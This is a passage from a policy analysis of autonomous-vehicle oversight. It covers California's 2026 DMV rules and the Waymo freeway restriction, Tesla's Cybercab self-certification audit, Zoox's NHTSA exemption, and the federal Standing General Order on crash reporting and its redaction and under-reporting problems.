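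The company must also describe its safety case, including how it addresses malfunctions, the safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV softened this requirement in response to comments. It dropped the word "completed" because companies revise their safety cases throughout a system's life. It decided not to ask for all the underlying evidence, which it said could be "highly technical and voluminous". It also dropped a proposal to make companies submit changes within 10 business days of any "material" modification, after commenters said the term was unclear.

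As a result, the DMV sees the description when a company applies for a permit or when the DMV asks for it. A company may update its software many times in between. The rules also do not require the DMV to have outside experts review the description.

### What the public can see

The new reporting sections do not require the DMV to publish the data. Companies submit a version that redacts what they consider confidential business information, and they have to justify the redactions. The public may be able to get this version through a California Public Records Act request.

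The DMV could still publish the reports, as it did with the disengagement tables. If it doesn't, outsiders could have less evidence than before, even though the DMV has more.

### What companies and local officials asked for

Companies won other changes too. The DMV had proposed that they use their permit applications to explain the cause of every hard-braking event and what they had done to fix it. It agreed that this would take too much manual work and kept only the measurements, noting that it could still ask about individual events. It also dropped a requirement for truck developers to list every route they would use, because they said the list would be hard to maintain as they grew.

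The DMV gave the truck companies only part of what they wanted. It kept a ban on driverless heavy trucks using local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, except on direct routes to places such as warehouses and fueling stations. It cited safety in residential neighborhoods and school zones. Local transportation agencies persuaded the DMV to let small autonomous shuttles carry passengers when a public body runs them or is a partner.

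Aurora, which tests driverless trucks in Texas, said it was "encouraged" by the final rules, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). Waymo said it was still reviewing them. Industry representatives said driverless trucks need no rest breaks and could run almost around the clock.

The Assembly paper raised several labor issues. The DMV had confirmed that remote staff may hold foreign driver's licenses, so companies can run their remote operations from other countries. Remote drivers of robotaxis have no limit on their hours, while taxi drivers must take a break of at least six hours after 12 hours of driving in a day, though the DMV's rules require companies to explain how they will prevent fatigue among remote drivers. The paper warned of a public backlash if the technology proved unsafe and people saw it only as a way to replace jobs.

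### Restrictions instead of suspension

Under the 2018 rules, the DMV's only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit, and it used them against just two companies. One was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Small rounding errors had caused the software to flag its location as wrong and shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. The DMV took away the company's permit, although NHTSA later found that Pony.ai had fixed the code immediately and that the three affected vehicles did not need to stay off the road.

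The other was Cruise, which agreed to halve its fleet in August 2023 because the DMV wanted something less drastic than a suspension but had no power to order it.

The 2026 rules let the DMV limit the number of cars in an area, their hours, or the places, road types and weather in which they operate. It can also require a company to put a test driver or support staff back in its cars. Normally it has to give 15 days' notice before suspending or revoking a testing permit and 30 days' notice before taking action on a deployment permit, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days for a deployment permit, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

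Partial restrictions make it easier for the DMV to act on limited evidence. Evidence of a problem on one type of road can justify keeping the cars off that type of road while the company investigates, even if it may not justify shutting down the whole service.

### Waymo on the freeways

On May 18, 2026, some Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones in the Bay Area, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The next day, a passenger posted that his Waymo had "blasted through cones", swerved around trucks and sped away from police, as Barmann reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). Waymo stopped using freeways that month.

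In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to fix the problem, according to a TechCrunch story that KQED cites. The remedy was a software update meant to handle construction and emergency road closures better. A federal recall does not necessarily take cars off the road. By the end of July, Waymo was returning to freeways, as Holt reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

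The update did not solve the problem. According to Kelety, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on November 5. In a separate incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get past a California Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers slow or stop traffic to protect people or equipment ahead.

The DMV restricted Waymo on November 11. A DMV spokesman told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an imminent hazard because its cars kept entering construction zones with workers and equipment in them. He said the latest incidents came after the "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed incidents in May. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only have suspended Waymo's permit, which would have stopped more than a million rides a month, or relied on Waymo to pull back voluntarily.

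The new routine reports might not have revealed the problem. A deployed robotaxi that drives into a closed lane and keeps going has no test driver to take over, so unless it gets stuck or crashes, its company has nothing to report except the miles. The DMV would have to learn about it from police, construction crews or passengers, or by asking the company.

To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its fix works. The rules do not specify how much data is enough, how many construction zones the cars must pass through or whether simulation counts. The last software update failed within four months, so the DMV has good reason to ask for more than a description of a new one. Useful evidence would include an explanation of why the earlier update failed and results from many real freeway closures with different layouts.

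Waymo may still be able to collect this evidence by testing on California's freeways with a driver in the seat, because the restriction applies to its deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo has meanwhile stopped freeway rides nationwide, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reported that California's restriction was still in force on November 18.

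## Self-certification: evidence that stays with the manufacturer

California could take Waymo off the state's freeways because the company needs state permits to operate there. NHTSA issues no equivalent permit that it could restrict. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and keep the supporting evidence unless the agency asks for it.

### How a car reaches the market

1. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set requirements for equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags.
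2. The manufacturer decides how to check its design against each standard. It can run the same test that NHTSA would run, or rely on simulations and engineering calculations.
3. The manufacturer attaches a label certifying that the car meets every standard that applies to it. It can then sell the car.
4. NHTSA may buy the model from a dealer, pay a laboratory to test it and publish the results.
5. If the car turns out to violate a standard, or has a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, the manufacturer must recall it and fix it for free.

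By law, a company may not certify a car if reasonable care would have shown it that the certificate was materially false or misleading. A company therefore needs some basis for its certificate but does not have to send that basis to anyone. Outsiders usually see nothing until NHTSA publishes a test or the company announces a recall. NHTSA tests only some models, and it cannot buy a robotaxi from a dealer if the manufacturer runs the whole fleet itself.

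### Tesla's Cybercab

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began offering paid rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that the car met all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit of about 1,000 vehicles the same day. NHTSA will examine the data Tesla relied on and how much the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

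The federal brake standard requires brakes to be "activated by means of a foot control" (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla's main defense to be that a rule written for human drivers doesn't apply to a driverless car. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car, which could conflict with a rule against disabling required safety equipment.

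These questions come from an order that NHTSA issued on September 10. Tesla must answer the order's 21 requests fully and truthfully, under oath, or face penalties of up to $139 million. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until October 30. The public version of its response is a single sentence, in which Tesla claims that the entire file is confidential business information. Unless NHTSA rejects that claim, passengers can't find out why Tesla considers the car legal.

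NHTSA thus got Tesla's explanation about eight weeks after the first paid ride. In an earlier case, Amazon-owned Zoox said in July 2022 that its robotaxi without manual controls met all the standards. NHTSA took until December 2024 to issue an inspection report listing "multiple apparent noncompliances," according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025).

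### No standard for driving

NHTSA's audit of the Cybercab examines the car's equipment, because the federal standards don't cover driving. Its findings won't show whether the car stops for a school bus.

NHTSA can still treat dangerous driving as a defect, and anyone can petition it to investigate. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a September 2026 petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA is deciding whether to grant the petition. Tesla's own logs would presumably show how fast every car went through every school zone, but the petitioner has no right to see them.

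NHTSA now wants to write standards for driving. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA planned to start by asking for public comment in October 2026. *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported that the Department of Transportation was still working to update its rules late that month.

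NHTSA's July 2026 press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a $5 million consortium to gather data for these standards. The project will last three years, so it may end after Morrison's target date.

Federal standards must be objective. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. That certainty is easy to provide for stopping distance, which a laboratory can measure on a track, but harder to provide for driving. Developers can tune their software to the test scenes if NHTSA publishes a fixed set, but they can't be sure in advance that their cars will pass if it varies them.

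The agency has made more progress on removing equipment rules written for human drivers. It began eight rulemakings in about a year, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026), and in June it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human can drive. The existing standards stay in force until it finishes the rulemakings.

### Exemptions as a small approval regime

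A company can ask NHTSA to exempt a vehicle that does not meet its safety standards. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), by the law firm Sidley, describes one exemption route for non-commercial research and demonstrations and another, known as Part 555, for commercial vehicles. Zoox has used both routes.

In August 2025, NHTSA let Zoox demonstrate specific vehicles on public roads but barred the company from selling them or charging for rides. Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that the vehicles met all federal standards, according to Just Auto. NHTSA also closed its investigation.

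To charge for rides, Zoox had to show that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met the standards. NHTSA put the application in a public docket, with redactions where Zoox had asked for confidentiality. In March, NHTSA (2026) invited comments on the application's merits and on what conditions to impose. On July 30, it granted an exemption that covers parts of eight standards and lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

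The table compares Zoox's position with that of a company that self-certifies an automated vehicle. The conditions come mainly from *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson.

| | Self-certifying company | Zoox under its exemption |
|---|---|---|
| What it must show NHTSA before launch | Nothing, unless NHTSA asks | That the vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one |
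| Who decides | The company | NHTSA, after public comment |
| What the public can see | The certification label | The redacted application, the comments and NHTSA's reasons |
| What it reports about driving | Certain crashes | Crashes, and monthly counts of events such as disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations |
| Federal limits on operation | None specific to automated driving | No driving in bad weather, no unaccompanied children under eight, and remote assistants always available |
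| What NHTSA can do about bad driving | Investigate a defect and seek a recall | Change, suspend or revoke the authorization |

NHTSA judged Zoox's equipment and its driving separately. Morrison told Carrier Management (2026) that the vehicle's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements, but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately". The exemption therefore starts with a limited authorization, which NHTSA may expand as the technology matures (NHTSA, 2026).

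The monthly disengagement reports bring back a measure that California had dropped three months earlier, but the measure now tracks a single company, which is what it is best suited to do.

However, Zoox faces this scrutiny because its vehicle lacks conventional equipment, regardless of how well it drives. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so its much larger fleet needs no exemption. If Zoox put the same software into an ordinary car, it could self-certify and would no longer have to send NHTSA the monthly reports.

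NHTSA's rule changes could have the same effect. The agency expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it updates the equipment standards. If it finishes those updates before it has a standard for driving, companies with vehicles like Zoox's will be able to self-certify, and NHTSA will lose the exemption reports unless it finds another way to require them. According to Baker Donelson, NHTSA wants the data from these reports to help write the national driving standard.

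In July, NHTSA also gave its administrator discretion to exempt vehicles that a company has already built, which may make companies less willing to apply for exemptions in advance. A company whose certification fails could ask for an exemption afterward, although NHTSA could refuse.

### Texas

Texas relies much more than California on companies' own statements. Until 2025 it required no state permit for driverless vehicles. Senate Bill 2807, passed that year, requires companies to get authorization from the Texas DMV before operating commercially without a human driver.

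In Texas, an applicant states in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic laws, record data, comply with federal vehicle law and bring themselves to a safe state if the system fails. It must also give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The law requires neither a minimum test mileage nor a safety case. The state's main check comes after launch, when the Texas DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorization if the vehicles endanger the public.

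The statement about federal law adds little evidence of its own. For a car like the Cybercab, it depends on the same federal certification that NHTSA is auditing.

### Voluntary safety self-assessments

NHTSA's 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, also invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments on twelve topics, including the operational design domain, testing methods, cybersecurity and what the vehicle does after a crash. NHTSA did not approve the documents or set a deadline. The guidance asked how companies approached each topic, so a company could answer without giving a crash rate or any test results.

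By late 2019, fewer than 20 companies had published a safety self-assessment, less than half the number that had filed disengagement reports in California for 2018. Uber published its assessment in November 2018, eight months after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates crashes, reviewed the program while investigating the Tempe crash. It found that the assessments varied widely in detail and that NHTSA had no process for evaluating them. It recommended that NHTSA evaluate the assessments and make them mandatory for companies testing on public roads, but NHTSA kept them voluntary. In July 2026, NHTSA announced its first update to the technical guidance since 2017, with new material on emergency responders, remote assistance and safety management.

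### Does silence reveal bad results?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, companies will disclose their quality even if no rule requires it. Suppose five robotaxi companies have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 injury crashes per million miles, and passengers know these rates but not which company has which.

If every company stays silent, passengers assume the average rate of 3 for each, so the companies with rates of 1 and 2 gain by publishing their rates. The remaining companies now average 4, so the company with a rate of 3 publishes too. The last two average 4.5, so the company with a rate of 4 publishes. Only the worst company stays silent, and passengers can work out its rate.

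For this to happen, companies must know their own results, and passengers must know that they do. Waymo drives far enough to measure its injury crash rate, and it publishes comparisons with human drivers. A startup may not have driven enough to know its rate, so its silence may mean only that it has little data.

Companies must also lose little business by publishing. Suppose each company that publishes loses as much business as it would from an extra 1.2 crashes per million miles, because competitors learn from the data or lawyers use it in court. The companies with rates of 1 and 2 still publish. The company with a rate of 3 does not, because publishing would lower the rate passengers assume by only 1, from 4 to 3. Three companies then stay silent, and passengers can't tell which has a rate of 3 and which has a rate of 5. Tesla's and Waymo's confidentiality claims suggest that companies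 expect disclosure to hurt their business.

Readers must also be able to check and compare what companies publish. Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, announced that it had "65% fewer collisions" than human ride-hailing drivers over its first million miles. Chen and Shladover used Uber's data for San Francisco and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than human drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often. They suspected that the research behind Cruise's comparison had counted some human crashes twice. Their own samples were too small to settle which cars were safer, but the disagreement shows that a company with a doubtful record can still publish a favorable comparison.

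Finally, the audience must notice when a company stays silent and act on it. Chen and Shladover report that companies stopped giving the DMV their mileage and disengagements once they moved to deployment and no longer had to. If silence had hurt them, the safer companies would have had a reason to keep reporting, although disengagements were a poor way to prove safety and the CPUC still collected mileage. Pedestrians and cyclists can't punish a company for its silence, because they don't choose which robotaxis drive past them.

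Investors may pay more attention. Tesla's shares fell about 6 percent the day after the Cybercab audit opened, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. But Tesla had also disappointed investors with an update about the car, and the audit was a visible government action, so they could react to it without inferring anything from Tesla's silence.

These conditions hold best for a large company and a standard measure, such as injury crashes per million miles. If a company with millions of driverless miles refused to publish that figure, readers would have some reason to suspect that it was bad.

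### The case for self-certification

Self-certification lets companies launch new designs quickly. Tesla started charging for Cybercab rides without waiting for NHTSA, while Zoox got permission for commercial service four years after it first certified its vehicle. Cruise applied for an exemption for its Origin shuttle and never received one, according to InsideEVs. NHTSA has acknowledged that its exemption process is too slow and poorly suited to automated vehicles. If the new vehicles are safer than human drivers, these delays lead to preventable deaths.

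Manufacturers also understand their designs better than regulators do, and a regulator that defines safety too early may get it wrong. The brake pedal rule made sense when every car had a human driver, but now it can block a design that doesn't need a pedal.

Regulators can also misjudge how fast a technology will improve. In 2024 NHTSA required new cars to have more capable automatic emergency braking by September 2029. In November 2026 it proposed a two-year delay because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary, and found it especially confusing because the government is speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles that rely on automatic braking.

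These are good arguments against making every company wait for approval, but they don't justify keeping the evidence private. NHTSA could let a company launch on its own certificate and require it to file the technical basis the same day, with a redacted version for the public. Tesla needed a basis for its certificate before September 3, so sending that basis to NHTSA should not have delayed the launch much.

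NHTSA also would not have to define safe driving before imposing a filing requirement. A company could choose its own measures and explain why they are adequate, as it does in a safety case. The BUILD 250 Act, a draft House bill, would require this for automated commercial vehicles. The manufacturer would have to document its testing and show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. According to Baker Donelson, efforts in Congress appear to have stalled for now.

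## Crash reporting after release: the federal Standing General Order

NHTSA doesn't review driving software before launch, so much of what it learns about automated driving comes from crashes. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order that requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. IIHS (2026), a research group funded by insurers, calls it the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. Companies have filed thousands of reports under the order. But a company can only report the crashes it hears about, and it can ask NHTSA to withhold its description of a crash from the public.

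### Legal basis

The Safety Act, the main federal law on vehicle safety, lets NHTSA "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". NHTSA used this power to issue *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The order binds only the companies that NHTSA serves with it, so a startup has no duty to report until it is served, and car owners never have to report. NHTSA first served 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing companies and software developers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). In 2026 the order covered 106.

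NHTSA already had early-warning rules for vehicle defects, but they were poorly suited to automated driving. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that manufacturers file reports under these rules quarterly, and only if someone has claimed that a defect was to blame. The reports don't identify cars with automated driving or Level 2 assistance. Small manufacturers don't have to report injuries, and a company that operates robotaxis but doesn't make vehicles usually doesn't have to report anything.

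### A pothole in Dallas

In September 2026 an automated Tesla Model Y drove over a pothole near a work zone in Dallas at about 29 mph. One of its two riders claimed to have sought medical care. These details come from The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an online copy of a report in NHTSA's data. Tesla had to file the report under the current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

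The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A company may have to report a crash even if its automated car hits nothing, for example if the car brakes suddenly and another driver swerves into a lamppost.

A company must report a crash only if the system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. NHTSA chose this window to allow for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is in control. The window also stops a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed back control a second before impact.

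The deadline depends on severity. A company has five calendar days to report a crash if someone died or was taken to a hospital for treatment, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deployed in any of the vehicles. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs a tow. The data list the Dallas crash as a minor injury with hospitalization, so the five-day deadline would apply.

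The five days start when the company has notice of the crash. A passenger's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company hasn't checked the claim. Tesla therefore couldn't wait for medical records. If nobody had claimed an injury and the pothole had only damaged the car, Tesla could have waited until the 15th of the following month.

If Tesla later learns that the injury was more serious, it must update the report by the 15th of the next month. The same applies to new information in eight other fields, such as the damage to the car or whether the system was engaged. Tesla doesn't have to look for any of this information.

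NHTSA publishes the reports monthly, after removing personal information, the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of $139 million, the same maximum that Tesla faces in the Cybercab audit.

### Three versions of the order

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive changes. The table compares the original with the 2023 and 2025 versions.

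| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | One day, then an update on day 10 | One day, then an update within 10 days | Five days |
| Air bag deployment or tow-away only | One day, then an update on day 10 | Five days | Five days, but tow-aways count only for automated driving |
| Other crashes with automated driving | All, monthly | All, monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something |
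| Month with no crashes | Company confirms it has nothing to report | Same | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

The strictest part of the original order was its one-day reporting deadline, described in Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) relaxed it. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) lists a new five-day deadline for less serious crashes among the main changes, along with a revised definition of "engaged". Companies still had to report crashes involving an air bag deployment or a tow-away, but they could now do so four days later than before.

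The version that took effect on June 16, 2025, removed some crashes from the data. If a car using Level 2 assistance hits a guardrail and needs a tow truck, its manufacturer no longer has to report the crash unless an air bag deployed, someone went to a hospital or the crash met another of the remaining criteria. In its statement *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), the consumer research group Consumer Reports called this the most notable change.

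The data also no longer include minor collisions in which someone else runs into a robotaxi and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000. NHTSA wanted to filter out crashes in which the automated vehicle was standing still, although it recognizes that a stationary vehicle can contribute to a crash. If a robotaxi freezes in a traffic lane and another car bumps into it without hurting anyone, the crash may now be missing from the federal data.

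The wording for pedestrians and cyclists also changed. The 2023 version covered crashes that "involved" a vulnerable road user, while the 2025 version covers crashes in which a vehicle strikes one. If a car using driver assistance swerves around a cyclist and scrapes a parked van, its manufacturer may no longer have to report the crash.

The change to duplicate reports probably removed less safety evidence. Previously, a manufacturer, a software developer and a fleet operator might all have reported the same crash. NHTSA said the extra reports had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. Readers can no longer compare several companies' accounts of one crash, but a company with materially different information still has to report it.

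Without the empty monthly reports, NHTSA can no longer tell whether a company had no crashes that month or failed to file a report, whereas California's DMV can under the state's 2026 rules.

NHTSA had practical reasons for dropping the one-day deadline. Companies complained that it made inaccurate reports more likely and forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays. NHTSA's own follow-up often didn't begin for several days, and most companies contacted the agency directly after particularly noteworthy crashes.

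These changes make it risky to compare crash counts from before and after June 2025. A carmaker's reported Level 2 crashes could fall simply because it stopped reporting tow-aways.

### What the data contain

NHTSA publishes the data on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, with separate files for automated driving, Level 2 assistance and crashes in which the company didn't report which kind of system was engaged. Each row lists the company, the vehicle, the month, the type of road, what the car hit and whether police investigated, along with a narrative of what happened before, during and after the crash.

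NHTSA's analysts found 1,493 separate crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which a Level 4 or Level 5 system, which needs no human ready to take over, was engaged. Espeland (2026) presented this total in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* and said that the statistics were descriptive and not claims about safety. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) sorted the crashes by what the vehicle was doing beforehand and by the type of collision.

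Companies have filed more reports about driver assistance. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had reported nearly 4,000 Level 2 crashes, about 85 percent of the industry's total, which implies roughly 4,700 for all companies. According to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla's monthly count reached a record 236 in July 2026, including four fatal crashes.

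In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the data collection, NHTSA estimates that it will receive 3,704 new Level 2 crash reports a year, which it says is consistent with what it has been receiving. It also estimates 5,425 reports a year for automated driving. Automated vehicle companies reported 927 crashes in the twelve months covered by the California State Assembly's paper, so either reports will grow very fast or the second estimate is too high.

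Counting rows in the data can overstate the number of crashes, because one crash can produce an original report, several updates and a report from another company. NHTSA gives related reports a shared incident number, but the match can fail if a vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong. Companies have also mistakenly filed Level 2 crashes as automated driving crashes, and vice versa, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct this.

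First reports can be wrong because companies have to file before they have checked the facts. A car may transmit notice of an air bag deployment within minutes, before its manufacturer knows whether anyone was hurt. This is a reasonable tradeoff for speed, but readers should treat the first version of a report as provisional in its account of injuries and causes.

### Why a company with better telemetry can look worse

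Some manufacturers learn of a serious crash almost immediately through telemetry, the data a car sends them over a wireless connection, and can see whether driver assistance was on. Others hear about it only if the owner, a lawyer or a journalist contacts them, and that person may not mention driver assistance. NHTSA therefore warns that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

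Suppose two carmakers, C and D, each have a million cars on the road, and their customers use driver assistance for the same number of miles. C's system is twice as safe, so its cars have 100 crashes a year that meet the reporting criteria, while D's have 200.

| | Carmaker C | Carmaker D |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that meet the criteria | 100 | 200 |
| Crashes the carmaker hears about | 95 | 50 |
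| Of those, crashes where it learns that driver assistance was on | 95 | 30 |
| Crashes in the federal data | 95 | 30 |

C is half as dangerous as D but looks more than three times as dangerous. Mileage figures would not correct this, because both fleets drive the same distance and the error comes from crashes missing from the reports. If D installed C's telemetry, its count would rise from 30 to about 190 even if its cars drove no differently.

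A manufacturer may not learn of a fatal crash involving its own system for weeks. Ford learned of one involving BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, in San Antonio two weeks afterward from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* takes this account from the National Transportation Safety Board, which found that Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise but had not designed those data programs to transmit crash data. Under the order, Ford's time to report each crash began only when it learned of the crash.

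Tesla's 85 percent share has at least three possible explanations. Its customers may use driver assistance for more miles than other drivers do, as Lambert believes. Tesla may also find out about more of its crashes than other companies do, or cars using its system may crash more often. The crash reports can't show which of these explanations are correct.

This problem affects robotaxi data less. The operator monitors its own fleet, and the cars carry many sensors, so the operator will rarely overlook a serious crash. But the federal data include neither mileage nor fleet size, so they can't provide a crash rate.

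### Narratives that only the regulator can read

A company may claim that three parts of a report are confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. To hide part of a narrative, it puts brackets around the text and sends NHTSA's lawyers a letter justifying the claim. NHTSA tells companies to keep such claims narrow, but text under a properly filed claim stays hidden until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on it.

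NHTSA declared in advance that everything else on the form would be public. This wording matters because the Supreme Court held in 2019 that business information counts as confidential at least when a company normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. NHTSA explicitly states in the order that it gives no such assurance for the remaining fields.

Companies use the exceptions very differently. Lambert found that Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9 percent of its Level 2 reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which a Tesla was stationary in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. NHTSA receives the unredacted text and can look for a pattern, but other Tesla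 drivers can't find out what the company told the agency.

Outsiders can recover some of the missing information. Lambert matches Tesla's reports to news stories using the city, the vehicle and the time of the crash, and has connected driver assistance to deaths that the press had covered as ordinary accidents. A match establishes that the system was on shortly before or during the crash, but not that it caused the crash. A narrative might help determine the cause.

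Some details of a crash could show competitors how a company's software works. That justifies redacting a sentence about, say, how the software classifies objects. It is a weak reason to redact a whole narrative, since most of it describes events on a public road that police and witnesses could also describe. The Dallas report, also from Tesla, has a readable account of the pothole and the riders. Consumer Reports wants "a heavy presumption of transparency" for crashes on public roads.

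NHTSA says federal law prevents it from giving the confidential text to the states, so a state transportation department sees the same redacted file as the public. California avoids this problem by requiring companies to send their crash reports directly to its DMV.

### Cruise and hard braking

Crash reports are most useful when they prompt NHTSA to ask for more data. In December 2022 the agency opened an investigation of Cruise after complaints that the company's robotaxis braked too hard or got stuck in traffic. The incidents included three crashes in which someone ran into a Cruise car from behind after it braked.

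Three crashes could have been bad luck. No federal rule had required Cruise to report hard braking that didn't end in a crash, so NHTSA couldn't tell from federal reports how often it happened. The agency therefore examined Cruise's own records, which covered thousands of hard-braking events, and found that ten had ended in a crash.

In August 2024 Cruise recalled almost 1,200 vehicles to fix the braking software, and NHTSA closed its investigation after 20 months. By then Cruise had already halted its driverless service after a crash that injured a pedestrian. The investigation produced evidence that the crash reports alone could not have provided, but too slowly to protect many of the people who had shared the road with Cruise's cars.

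The 2025 version of the order would make a similar problem harder to spot. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the car behind taps its bumper, the company no longer has to report the crash unless the damage probably exceeds $1,000 or the crash meets one of the five-day criteria. NHTSA said that reports of such minor crashes rarely led to action. That may be true of most individual reports, but a cluster of similar ones can reveal a software fault before it causes a serious injury.

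### The 2026 renewal and the dispute over burden

In late 2024, Reuters reported that one of President-elect Trump's transition teams had recommended scrapping the order, and Consumer Reports campaigned to keep it. NHTSA instead revised the order in 2025 and extended the reporting duty until April 2028.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal paperwork requirements, must also approve the data collection. Its previous approval, from March 2023, lasted three years. In March 2026 NHTSA proposed a three-year extension and received 14 comments, most of which supported the extension but asked for changes to the order. NHTSA rejected the changes and sent its request to OMB in May without altering the order. Companies have continued to report since then, including the crashes from July and September 2026.

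Manufacturers mostly argued about how much work reporting takes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, asked for a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days and questioned NHTSA's burden estimates. NHTSA kept the calendar days, noting that companies can file early and update their reports later.

NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours and that all companies together will spend 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the order. It puts the labor cost at about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 per company. Reports on complicated crashes surely take longer, as NHTSA acknowledges. But even if the cost were several times higher, it would be small for a large carmaker.

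Consumer Reports considers under-reporting the bigger problem. It says many companies have "drastically underreported crashes", and it wants any manufacturer that can technically monitor its cars to be required to find and report their crashes. NHTSA responded to the complaints about notice by pointing out that its definition of notice already covers information from any source. That doesn't solve the problem at Ford, which had no information about the crash until someone else told it.

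NHTSA checks for missing reports by comparing what companies file with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. It rejected independent verification of each report because this would delay the information and cost more. That is sensible for an initial alert, but NHTSA could still audit a sample of reports afterward.

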